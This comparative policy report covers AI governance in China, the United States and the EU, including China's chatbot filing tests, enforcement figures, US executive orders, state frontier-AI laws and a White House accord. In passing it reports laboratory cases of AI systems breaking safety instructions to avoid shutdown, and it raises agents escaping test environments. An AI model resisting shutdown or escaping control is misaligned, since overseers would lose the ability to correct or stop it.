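# Competing models of AI governance and the case for shared benefit-sharing rules

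## The three models and the bargain in question

China, the United States and the European Union govern artificial intelligence (AI) differently, and each offers its approach as a model for other countries. Researchers and diplomats have suggested that states with very different political systems could jointly control AI's most dangerous abilities and share its civilian benefits among those that take part. Discussions of both subjects rely on a few terms that officials tend to use loosely.

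The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), written by 40 experts serving in a personal capacity, describes AI systems as machines that perceive, learn and act, inferring from their inputs how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. Much AI does one job, such as reading a medical scan. General-purpose systems can perform, or adapt to perform, a wide variety of tasks. *Advanced AI* means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, so the systems it covers change as the technology improves. One study that the panel cites found that the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. A treaty that named the advanced systems of one year would therefore soon be regulating ordinary products. American officials in late 2026 prefer the term "super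 intelligence" for the same technology. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, the American and Chinese presidents agreed on that term.

A *dangerous capability* is an AI system's ability to cause mass harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) places cyberattacks and biological and chemical risks under malicious use, and loss of control under malfunction, which can cause harm that nobody intended. The United Nations panel found no reliable method for keeping control of highly autonomous systems, and it cites laboratory cases in which AI systems broke their safety instructions to avoid a shutdown. American officials name much the same dangers. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, said that talks with China could cover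 uncontrollable AI agents (systems that plan and act on their own) and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors. Agreeing on these categories is easier than agreeing on a threshold, which is still unsettled. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) includes among its research questions which capabilities governments should agree are too dangerous to spread.

Many of these abilities are *dual-use*, meaning that they have both civilian and harmful or military uses. A system that finds flaws in software can help a bank repair them or a thief exploit them. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), people across industry and government saw Mythos, a model that the American company Anthropic had withheld as too powerful, as an unprecedented cyberweapon. This complicates any plan to share the benefits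 of AI, because what a government shares for good purposes may also be used for harm.

### Three ways of governing AI

A *governance model* is the combination of laws, institutions and industrial policy a state uses to steer AI. The common labels come from *Digital Empires*, in which Anu Bradford (2024), a law professor at Columbia University, distinguished state-driven, market-driven and rights-driven ways of regulating the digital economy as a whole, including social media, privacy and competition law. In her account, each model grew out of its own economic theory, political ideology and cultural identity. Others have since applied the scheme to AI, including Xiaotong Sun in the University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths*.

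In a *state-led model*, the government sets the goals of AI development and approves or registers services before release. China is the main case. Bradford says its government wants technological dominance, social harmony and control over what citizens communicate. It let companies such as Alibaba and Tencent grow under lax rules, relied on them to watch and control their own users, and later used competition law against them when it judged that they had become too powerful. The results include highly successful technology firms, but also the large-scale filtering of online content and the police use of facial recognition that critics abroad condemn. Sun finds that China regulates AI step by step, with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, and other departments jointly issuing narrow rules as new uses appear.

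In a *market-led model*, companies decide what to build and release, and government intervenes selectively. This is the usual label for the United States. According to Bradford, the model's defenders argue that intervention makes markets less efficient, slows innovation and threatens liberty, and they reserve a role for the state mainly in national security. Bradford credits the model with many of Silicon Valley's innovations. Critics blame it for corporate surveillance, manipulation of users and the spread of disinformation. Sun notes that Congress had enacted no comprehensive AI law by early 2026, although nearly 40 states pursued AI legislation in 2025.

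Under a *rights-based model*, binding law sets duties according to the risk to people's safety and rights. The European Union is the standard case. In *The Geopolitics of Digital Regulation*, the legal scholar Aziz Huq (2025) summarises the EU's AI Act of 2024 as sorting AI risks by the magnitude of the harm and attaching different duties to each class. Bradford contrasts the American worry that governments do not understand technology with the European worry that technology companies do not understand constitutional democracy or their users' rights. Civil rights advocates praise the European approach. Industry representatives call it overprotective, and critics often blame it for Europe's shortage of large technology firms.

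All three labels simplify, as Bradford herself says. The United States does not always defer to markets, the Chinese state does not control everything, and Europe sometimes puts other aims ahead of users' rights. Huq goes further and considers the contrast between the United States and Europe exaggerated, because the American state has long funded its technology industry; the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 authorised about $39 billion in incentives for making chips, plus a 25% tax credit. He still finds it reasonable to treat the Chinese model as distinct, but he explains states' behaviour more by their interests than by their ideas. Wenlong Li, whose work Sun discusses, objects that the labels leave out disagreements within each system and the gap between legal texts and enforcement. The labels are best treated as names for tendencies, and only comparative evidence can show whether those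 tendencies lead to different results.

### Three questions and one bargain

Debate about the models tends to mix three questions: which model a state should adopt at home, what rival states must agree on across borders whatever they do at home, and whether sharing benefits makes such an agreement easier to reach and keep. Answering one does not answer the others. European law might protect patients and job applicants better than American law does, but that would not settle whether American and Chinese officials can stop an AI system from helping a terrorist make a pathogen. A government might also admire China's registration rules but refuse any foreign inspection of its own data centres.

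Governments have fewer things to settle with each other than a national rulebook covers. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* favours agreements that define the capabilities of concern, unite governments around a shared interest in non-proliferation (keeping those capabilities from spreading) and leave room for later monitoring, for instance by tracking where AI chips are. Even these few things can be hard to agree on, since governments guard this kind of information closely.

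Under the proposed bargain, states accept limits on dangerous capabilities and receive civilian benefits in return. *Benefit sharing* is the deliberate transfer of AI resources, access or proceeds to states that would not otherwise get them. It becomes *conditional access* when recipients must follow agreed safety rules to keep receiving these benefits. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) treats lower risk as the main reason to sign a treaty and benefit sharing as a further inducement for states that do not lead in AI. The review also describes a stricter plan by Robert Trager and colleagues, in which an international organisation would certify that states comply with safety standards, and certified states would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. The best-known precedent is the nuclear order, in which states that renounced nuclear weapons gained a claim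 to civilian technology.

A bargain of this kind works only if the benefit is worth having and the giver can withhold it. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, written for the research organisation GovAI, Clare, Manning and Dennis warn that markets may spread the benefits anyway. Users in more than 150 countries have downloaded open-source models hundreds of millions of times, and nobody can take those copies back. The price of access to advanced models is also falling rapidly.

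Broad restrictions on development also forgo the benefits that development would bring, leaving less that states could share. According to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), most proposals of this type provide for an end to the agreement because of these lost benefits. A narrow limit preserves more of the benefits, but works only if engineers can separate the dangerous abilities from the useful ones.

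### Frontier states and the rest

*Frontier states* are those that build advanced AI, which in 2026 means chiefly the United States and China. According to estimates reported by the United Nations panel, the United States has 75% of the computing power among the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15%, and companies in these two countries develop almost all leading general-purpose models. The European Union has the third governance model but is not a frontier power. It writes rules largely for systems that foreign companies build, and in a negotiation over limits its position would arguably be closer to that of the non-frontier states than to that of China or the United States.

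Frontier and non-frontier governments want different things from a bargain. Rein Tammsaar, the Estonian ambassador who co-chaired the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, told Kawamori in *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* that developing countries worry about falling too far behind to catch up. Non-frontier governments look to AI for growth, health care and education, and some also want their own capabilities and a say in how the technology develops. Frontier governments may share for strategic reasons. Clare and colleagues mention winning markets and partners from a rival, drawing other states into common safety standards, and spreading defensive tools, such as those for detecting emerging pandemics. These motives can conflict. A state that seeks self-determination sees dependence on a foreign supplier as a drawback, but the supplier's government may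 welcome the influence this gives it.

A state that builds no advanced AI gives up a future option when it accepts limits, and in return it gets benefits it lacks. The United States and China already have much of the benefit, and each would want restraint from the other. Sharing might still help between them, since Clare and colleagues suggest that it could make "losing" an AI race seem less damaging, but that is a conjecture about motives. If many smaller states joined a scheme, that would be weak evidence that the two rivals would accept one between themselves.

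The smaller states still matter. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* starts from a treaty between the NATO members and China. Some states with much less, but not negligible, capability to develop frontier AI remain outside it. The signatories would have reason to press those states to join, because frontier AI development anywhere would endanger everyone.

### Common limits without a common system

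Countries can agree on limits without making their domestic systems alike, because an agreement can fix an outcome and let each government choose its own legal means. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty left much open in this way. According to the commentary in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), each country settled the details of inspection with the International Atomic Energy Agency, outside the treaty text.

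China and the United States have already agreed on a few limits on AI. In November 2024 they agreed to keep it out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Two years later, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, which Bessent said had "nothing to do with competition". Neither agreement required China to loosen its censorship or the United States to license chatbots. But both concern governments' use of AI in their own armed forces, and the account of the second rests on Bessent's television interview. Limits on what private companies may build or release would interfere more with domestic law.

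For this reason, critics doubt that governments can keep the international limit separate from the domestic system. The difficulty arises even with a modest step, such as the September 2026 agreement between the United States and China to set up a channel for communicating about dangerous AI incidents. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, pointed out in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first need a domestic system requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. This could mean a new nationwide duty on companies in the United States, and both governments would have to decide how much a rival may learn.

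Industrial policy is also part of a governance model, and it arouses strong suspicion. When American officials raised the danger of runaway AI at talks in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese delegation turned the conversation to export controls, the legal limits on sending goods, software or services abroad. Jake Sullivan, then the American national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally see any American initiative to set limits as a "trap".

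The November 2026 meeting gave them little reason to think otherwise. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that new American curbs on AI chips took effect on the day the presidents met in Shenzhen, and that Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders the same day that his country opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. He also told Fox News that he and Xi both want moderate safety rules and would work on them together. Huq expects the rivalry to confine common rules to less important questions. This suggests that each rival needs some domestic means of carrying out a limit, and some reason to believe that the limit is not a hidden disadvantage. It does not show that rivals need the same domestic system before they can agree.

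### The kinds of evidence

Policymakers face what the United Nations panel calls an evidence dilemma, in which firm evidence may arrive too late to act on. Several kinds of evidence exist so far. Statutes and enforcement records show what a government demands and what it does, but not whether people are safer as a result. Comparative tests and surveys come closer to showing that, but countries differ in so many other ways that it is hard to isolate the effect of their AI rules. A treaty draft such as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* shows that the terms can be written down, but it is meant as an illustration and does not show whether any government would sign. Formal theory can identify when a rival gains by keeping its word, under assumptions that may not hold. Past bargains over nuclear technology, vaccines or the seabed involved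 real governments with something to lose, but they were not about AI. Technical studies can establish whether inspectors could detect a breach, but not whether a government would let them in. The diplomatic and aid record is the most direct evidence of what rival states will accept, as long as one separates what they have signed and delivered from what their leaders announced after a summit.

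## What China's rules require and how they are enforced

China has no general AI law, so a company may have to follow several narrower rules at once. These rules came after an industrial policy, the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which the State Council, China's cabinet, published in 2017. The plan aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with laws and ethical norms to follow in stages.

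### From the 2017 plan to the rules of 2026

China's first binding rules covered software already in wide use. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), a law firm's guide for clients, lists three regulations that took effect between March 2022 and August 2023. The regulation on recommendation algorithms, which choose what users see in a news feed or online shop, requires companies to file details of the algorithms with the authorities. The regulation on deep synthesis, meaning realistic artificial images, sound and video, requires labels and checks on users' identities. The regulation on generative AI services, such as chatbots, sets duties on training data, harmful content and user complaints.

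China widened its labelling duty on 1 September 2025. Online services must now put a visible mark on AI-generated material and a hidden one in the file's metadata, according to Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*, a lawyers' review of the year. In October 2025 China also amended its Cybersecurity Law to add an article on AI, effective 1 January 2026. People's Daily's *Legal tools essential for AI regulation* summarises the amendment as supporting basic research and calling for better ethics rules, closer monitoring of risks and stronger safety oversight. These are aims, and companies still have to consult lower-ranking rules to find out what to do.

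The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, finds that those rules concentrated on content, algorithms and data, and offered little guidance on ethics, autonomous agents or chatbots that imitate people. Five government departments filled one of these gaps with joint rules on human-like AI services, in force since 15 July 2026. They apply to services that imitate a person's character and way of talking to provide continuing emotional interaction, such as AI companions.

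China has been slower to pass a general AI law. Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins (2024), in *Comparative Global AI Regulation*, reported that the State Council and the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences both intended to work towards one, but that the outcome was uncertain. In its 2026 plan, the State Council promises to accelerate "comprehensive legislation" on AI, as translated in National Law Review's *China’s 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026). But none of the 14 draft laws that the plan schedules for submission to the legislature is an AI law. Vice Minister of Justice Wu Zeng repeated the promise in May, according to the state newspaper Global Times (*China to speed up legislation on development of AI, low-altitude economy*, 2026).

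Some Chinese practitioners defend this sequence. Mondaq's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Governance Calls For Effective Legislation*, an article from AFD China, argues that AI is too varied for one early law, and that narrow rules, court cases and local pilots show what works before the legislature writes it into law. The article also recommends raising the legal rank of the rules on algorithm registration and security assessment to make them easier to enforce.

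China's newest plans are for safety standards that cover AI models from development to use. Wang Ruomeng, an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, the country's main economic planning body, announced the work on 3 November 2026. According to Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn về quản lý AI*, Wang also expects developers to disclose safety risks, incidents and security flaws. To ease the burden, the commission plans transition periods and regulatory sandboxes, in which companies in a given industry can experiment under relaxed rules.

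### What a company does before it releases a chatbot

A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public must complete one of two procedures. According to Sabio (2026), in *What is China's AIGC Filing?*, a guide from a consultancy that helps foreign firms enter the market, it needs a full *filing* if it has developed or fine-tuned its own model, or runs a model independently. If its product only calls a model that has already gone through filing, the lighter *registration* is enough. Formally, these duties apply to services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, but Sabio reads this broadly enough to include coding assistants and customer-service tools.

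The tests for a filing come from *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China that took effect on 1 November 2025. It lists 31 safety risks in five groups: eight violations of "socialist core values", nine kinds of discrimination, five commercial violations, seven violations of other people's rights, and two failures of accuracy or usefulness in sensitive services such as medicine and finance. The standard classifies the 29 risks in the first four groups as "illegal and unhealthy" information.

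The company assesses itself, starting with its training data. It takes a random sample from each source, such as a website or an open dataset, before collecting anything, and samples the material again afterwards. It then filters all the data, with keywords, with classifiers (models that sort material into categories) or by hand. Next it builds three banks of test questions:

- at least 2,000 questions that cover all 31 risks and test what the model generates;
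- at least 500 questions that the model should refuse;
- at least 500 questions that the model should answer.

It must refresh each bank at least once a month. The standard then sets these minimum samples and limits:

| Check | Minimum sample | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Each data source, before and after collection | Random sample, size not fixed | At most 5% illegal or unhealthy |
| Filtered training data, by hand | 4,000 items of each type (text, images and so on) | At least 96% acceptable |
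| Filtered training data, by software | 10% of the data of each type | At least 98% acceptable |
| The model's answers, by hand | 1,000 questions | At least 90% free of all 31 risks |
| The model's answers, by software | 1,000 questions | At least 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

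A hypothetical company with a text chatbot samples 1,000 pages of a web forum and finds banned material on 60 of them, or 6%, so it may not use the forum. A news archive with 20 bad pages in 1,000 passes. After filtering, the company has 10 million texts. To pass, a reviewer who reads 4,000 of them must find no more than 160 bad ones (4%), and software that checks a million must find no more than 20,000 (2%).

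The company then tests the model. People check 1,000 answers by hand and find that 930 contain none of the 31 risks, which is above the required 900. The software check gives a similar result. The chatbot refuses 290 of the 300 questions it should refuse, which is above the required 285. But it also refuses 24 of the 300 questions it should answer, and the limit is 15. The model therefore fails, and the company has to make it less cautious and test it again.

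The 90% figure is an average over all the risks, with no separate pass mark for each one. The smallest permitted question bank has 2,000 questions and may contain as few as 50 on a given political risk. A random sample of 1,000 questions from that bank would include about 25 of those 50, and a model that failed all 25 could still pass.

The company submits its results through the local cyberspace office, and the Cyberspace Administration of China completes the filing at national level. Local offices handle registrations themselves. Once the service is public, the company must display the model's name and its filing or registration number. It must also have enough staff to monitor the service. It must act on complaints, suspend users who repeatedly enter banned material, and repeat its own safety assessment after important updates. A model that runs on a phone needs a keyword filter and a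 safety log on the device.

The procedure is demanding, but translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who published the standard in English, doubt that officials can enforce its stricter parts while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and change their models so quickly.

### Political control, consumer protection and dangerous capabilities

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. In the rules, it covers three aims that a foreign reader would probably separate: controlling political content, protecting consumers, and controlling dangerous capabilities.

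Political content gets the closest attention. The eight violations of socialist core values include inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the national image and undermining national unity, as well as terrorism, pornography and harmful falsehoods. A company must keep a library of at least 10,000 keywords and update it weekly. The library must include at least 200 keywords for each of the eight violations and at least 100 for each kind of discrimination. The test bank must contain at least 50 questions on each of these violations and each kind of discrimination, and at least 20 on each of the other risks, such as violating someone's privacy.

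A chatbot cannot pass by avoiding politics, because the questions it should answer include some on China's political system, beliefs, history and heroic martyrs. The general test still applies to its answers, so the standard in effect pushes companies towards acceptable answers on these subjects.

Consumer protection has grown quickly. Under the standard, a company needs a person's separate consent before it trains a model on sensitive personal information. It must also let users opt out of training on their conversations in no more than about four clicks. Under the rules on human-like services, providers may not offer virtual partners or family members to minors, and children under 14 need a guardian's consent for other human-like services. A service must remind users of the time after every two hours of continuous use. If a user seems suicidal, the provider must step in and notify a guardian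 or emergency contact.

Chinese AI rules often combine political control with consumer protection. The article that forbids providers to manipulate users' emotions also forbids content that incites subversion or promotes "historical nihilism", the Communist Party's term for accounts of history that it rejects. Counting Chinese AI rules therefore does little to show how much any one of them protects users or whether it deals with mass harm.

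The binding rules barely address mass harm. The standard's list of 31 risks does not explicitly include help with biological or chemical weapons, help with cyberattacks, or loss of human control. "Endangering national security" might cover some of these, but the standard does not require any test questions about weapons. Its limits would also be too loose for these risks. A company can tolerate a chatbot that gives a biased answer one time in ten, but a model that helped one in ten people trying to poison others would be disastrous. The standard does require companies to defend their models against hidden backdoors and malicious inputs, but these defenses do little to prevent the models from being used to harm people.

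Chinese guidance covers weapons misuse and loss of human control more fully than the binding rules do. The AI Safety Governance Framework, which the national cybersecurity standards committee published in 2024 and revised in 2025, lists both as risks of AI. But the framework is advisory, and companies do not have to pass any test under it before release. *Global Legislative Developments in AI Governance* (Sun and Yusufu, 2026), a study by legal scholars at Wuhan and Xinjiang universities, calls for preventive law with human oversight and "kill switches" for critical systems. The study describes the Chinese approach as giving equal weight to development and security.

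Ethics review comes closer to a binding control because it begins before a product reaches the public. Measures from March 2026 require organisations whose AI work may pose ethical risks to set up ethics committees, and require outside experts to review certain high-risk projects. The August 2025 draft listed research on systems that merge humans and machines, systems that steer public opinion, and highly autonomous decision systems, which bear on loss of control. But Latham & Watkins describe the final expert review as aimed at effects on people's behaviour, emotions or health, and an ethics review is not the same as testing whether a model can help someone build a weapon.

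China also has part of the reporting system that its planned incident channel with the United States would need. A September 2025 guide from the standards committee sorts generative AI incidents into four levels of severity. According to Mondaq, the guide tells providers to immediately report more serious incidents that happen five times within 24 hours, affect more than 10,000 users or could have harmful social effects. But its typical examples are grave violations of socialist core values and large data leaks. The scheme might not cover an AI agent that escaped from a company's test environment without harming users, although another government would want to know about such an event.

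The clearest sign of change is a draft proposal to restrict the transfer abroad of 23 AI technologies, reported in The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). These include the core technology of models that are trained on officially "important" data and have at least 2 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training), or that rank among the world's top ten on measures such as performance. A Commerce Ministry spokesperson justified the proposal as a way to prevent attacks on critical infrastructure and keep AI under human control, reasons that American officials would recognise.

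Unlike the chatbot rules, the draft would single out models by their size and ability. It would not limit what companies build or release inside China, and it would exempt open-source technology already in the public domain. Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters that anyone can download, is above the size limit but apparently exempt for this reason. The draft would therefore do little to keep a dangerous capability from spreading once a company has published it. It would also give China more control over technology in which its companies are increasingly competitive, and the same package covers solar and biomedical technology. Officials may want both to contain dangerous capabilities and to control competitive technology, but it is impossible to tell from the text alone which matters more to them.

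### Plans, data and open models

The state-led model also promotes AI. The Five-Year Plan for 2026 to 2030 aims to secure an efficient supply of computing power, algorithms and data, according to Xinhua's *China to refine AI-related legal framework* (2026), and the "AI Plus" initiative encourages the rest of the economy to use AI. Global Times' *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (2026) reports that more than 30% of larger manufacturers have adopted AI and that the core industry exceeds 1 trillion yuan, about $139 billion. These figures come from state media and do not separate the effects of policy from what companies would have done anyway.

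Local governments pursue their own industrial aims. Zhangjiang Science City, a technology district in Shanghai, accounts for about a fifth of China's chip industry, according to Global Times. Shanghai's cyberspace office, which polices AI content there, also oversaw the founding of an alliance of more than 30 companies that test whether they can read one another's hidden labels. The alliance serves both regulation and industrial policy, because a label that works on every platform is cheaper for companies and more useful to the police.

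China's data policy shows how promoting AI can soften its regulation. In November 2026 the National Data Administration published draft guidance to make more data available for training. ITHome's *国家数据局：建立人工智能企业输出的风险防控机制* reproduces the draft. Under it, authorities could reduce or waive a company's liability for harmful output if the company had obeyed the law and taken reasonable precautions. A company that later discovered a legal problem with its training data could keep its rights in the finished model if it accepted responsibility for the problem and keeping those rights broke no law. The filing standard requires companies to check their data sources before training, and the draft would limit their losses if the check missed a problem.

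This policy favours open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The Straits Times describes releasing weights as a way for Chinese companies to encourage developers to build on their models. Wang, of the planning commission, has promised that the government will keep encouraging open development until 2030. The proposed export rules would speed up licences for exports that involve open-source technology. Open-weight releases suit unconditional benefit sharing better than conditional access, because nobody can recall downloaded copies.

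### Filings, campaigns and penalties

The filing system is now a routine part of business. By 31 October 2026 the authorities had completed 1,245 filings and 955 registrations, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Together with earlier totals in TMTPost's *国家网信办：截至6月30日，累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) and ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026), the notice allows a comparison over six months:

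| Period in 2026 | New filings | New registrations | Total filings at end | Total registrations at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May and June | 120 | 68 | 988 | 598 |
| July and August | 124 | 133 | 1,112 | 731 |
| September and October | 133 | 224 | 1,245 | 955 |

New filings rose only slightly, while new registrations more than tripled, so most of the growth came from products that use a model someone has already filed. ABC Color points out that the totals do not equal the number of Chinese models or AI companies. The totals also can't be used to judge how strict the reviewers are, because the notices list successful applications but don't give the number that failed.

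The Cyberspace Administration and its local offices also run campaigns, called *Qinglang* ("clear and bright"), that each focus on one kind of abuse for some months. A 2025 campaign first targeted unfiled models, training data and missing labels, and then the use of AI for rumours, pornography, impersonation and fake accounts. Mondaq reports that Shanghai officials directed 15 large platforms to take part. By June 2025, platforms in the city had blocked or removed more than 820,000 items, acted against more than 1,400 accounts and taken down more than 2,700 AI agents. These figures measure enforcement activity rather than any reduction in harm, and a platform under pressure to show results may also remove lawful material.

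Penalties around the country have mostly concerned content or missing filings. In June 2025 Shanghai's cyberspace office summoned the operators of the app Zhumengdao because its virtual characters produced vulgar content. A Shanghai court sentenced two people to prison, one for four years and the other for 18 months, for developing an app that produced obscene content for profit. People's Daily reported that they had appealed. Police in Jiangsu province detained a man whom they accused of using AI to spread a false story that two officials had been punished. China counts both the Shanghai convictions and the Jiangsu detention as enforcement of AI rules, though an American or European observer might treat the first as ordinary criminal law and the second as a free speech matter.

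Fines are too small to change a large technology company's plans. The rules on human-like services allow fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $15,000) for serious violations or when a provider refuses to correct its conduct, and up to 200,000 yuan if a violation endangers life or health and causes harm. Losing access to the market is a greater threat. Officials can order a company to stop the service, and app stores must check a human-like product's safety assessment and filing before listing it. Regulators therefore have power over companies that depend on Chinese users, but much less over an anonymous developer or a company that sells only abroad.

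The largest exemption follows from the definition of a service. Sabio notes that systems for a company's own employees or for internal research usually need no filing. A laboratory could therefore train a highly capable model and use it internally for months without filing. That would be a serious gap in any system for controlling dangerous capabilities, since a model can escape human control or help its makers attack someone before its public release.

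Public bodies have no blanket exemption from registration when they offer AI services to the public. Sabio (2026), in *The Complete Guide to China's AIGC Registration*, found that Beijing's citizen hotline, provincial hospitals and the Xinhua news agency had registered applications. A system that police officers or soldiers use only internally would probably fall outside the procedure because it does not serve the public. The registration of a hotline's chatbot is therefore not evidence that the regulator supervises the state's more sensitive uses of AI.

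### How much the centre controls

Chun and colleagues argue that China's system is less centralised than "state-led" suggests, because it relies in practice on local innovation and competition between regions. In their account, mid-level officials, academics, companies, start-ups and think tanks help shape the rules over several rounds. They describe the system as a hybrid of European-style top-down direction and US-style laws for particular uses. Their 2024 paper relies on other researchers for much of its account of Chinese policymaking, but later documents support part of that account.

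About 40 organisations helped to draft the filing standard, including Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, DeepSeek and MiniMax, as well as universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. Companies therefore helped to write the tests they must pass, which could make the tests more practical, or easier. The list of drafters does not show who argued for the 90% pass mark, or whether anyone wanted a higher one.

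The rules on human-like services also changed after public consultation. According to Global Times' *China’s cyberspace authority releases draft measures to regulate anthropomorphic AI interaction services*, the December 2025 draft covered services that imitate people and provide emotional interaction. The final rules cover only services where this interaction is continuing, and expressly exclude customer service, work assistants, education and scientific research. This looks like a concession to business, although officials may simply have wanted a clearer definition.

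In the provinces, local offices handle registrations and review the safety assessments of human-like services every year. Shanghai had registered 211 generative AI services by early August 2026, according to TechNode's *Shanghai registers 11 more generative AI services, taking total to 211* (2026). A city that polices AI companies also wants their investment, so it has reasons both to enforce the rules and to accommodate the companies.

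This bargaining has limits. Companies can help choose test methods, and provinces can compete for investment, but neither decides whether criticism of the socialist system is allowed, and a full filing still has to go through the national regulator. The label "state-led" describes how goals and political boundaries are set fairly well, but it describes the technical rules and their daily application less well.

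The central government is also divided among bodies with different tasks. The Cyberspace Administration controls content, the planning commission promotes open models while preparing safety standards, the Commerce Ministry wants to restrict some exports, and the National Data Administration wants to give developers more data. An international limit on dangerous capabilities would need several of them to act together. None of their current procedures requires a company to prove that a model cannot help cause mass harm before the company trains it or uses it internally.

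## What American and European rules require and how they are enforced

The United States has no federal statute governing AI as a whole, and an American company can release an advanced chatbot without the kind of filing that China requires. Companies' binding duties come mainly from state laws, while the federal government relies on executive orders (the president's instructions to federal agencies) and promises from companies. The European Union has one binding law for all its member states, but the law's main duties on sensitive uses of AI do not apply until late 2027.

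### Federal orders and voluntary testing

President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of certain highly capable models to share safety test results with the government, according to Digital Watch's *Global AI governance and emerging regulatory approaches*. President Trump rescinded it in January 2025, on the day he returned to office. His AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for faster innovation, more data centres and wider use of American AI abroad. It also asked federal experts to evaluate leading models for national security risks, but it set out policies for agencies and put no duties on developers.

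The government returned to testing because of newer models' hacking abilities. On 2 June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It directs agencies to build a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. The order does not authorise any compulsory licence or permit.

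*Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for legislators, warns that major developers could decline to take part in the review, that narrow criteria could miss some models, and that the review may be too short to find the risks. The benchmark also measures only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would apparently not be covered.

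### State laws and company safety frameworks

State legislators have been much more active than Congress. Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) counts more than 1,800 AI bills in 46 state legislatures by July 2026. Many concern particular uses, such as hiring software or deepfakes, and only a few address the developers of the most advanced models.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act is the most important of these few laws because several leading developers are based there. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026). As enacted, it covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) and puts the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical safety incidents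 to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and protect employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risks. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

A *safety framework* is a document in which a company lists the dangerous capabilities it will test for and the safeguards it will apply if a model reaches a given threshold. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. Companies adopted these frameworks voluntarily and could weaken or ignore them when a rival pulled ahead. California now penalises large developers that break their own frameworks, but it lets them choose the thresholds and change the frameworks if they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. The law therefore enforces companies' current commitments without ensuring that those commitments are strict enough.

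New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will impose similar duties on large developers from 1 January 2027. It gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident, whereas California usually allows 15 days. Illinois has its own measure, Senate Bill 315. In June, Levy (2026) reported in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* that Illinois and other states were increasingly regulating AI, six months after Trump warned them not to.

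Some state laws that apply to more than frontier developers also matter for dangerous capabilities. In California, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system can no longer defend itself in a lawsuit by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. If an AI agent breaks into someone's computers, this rule could cost its developer more than failing to file a required report would.

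### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page of voluntary commitments. Microsoft's chief executive attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

Each company promises four layers of control. It monitors its models during training and use for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and for attempts to enter computer systems in unintended ways. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent committee of the board receives both sets of findings and makes sure the company fixes any problems. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't establish a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method.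 Two companies could therefore both report a successful audit after very different tests.

The companies set the first dates at a meeting with federal officials on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December 2026 they are to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a process for their internal controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by then.

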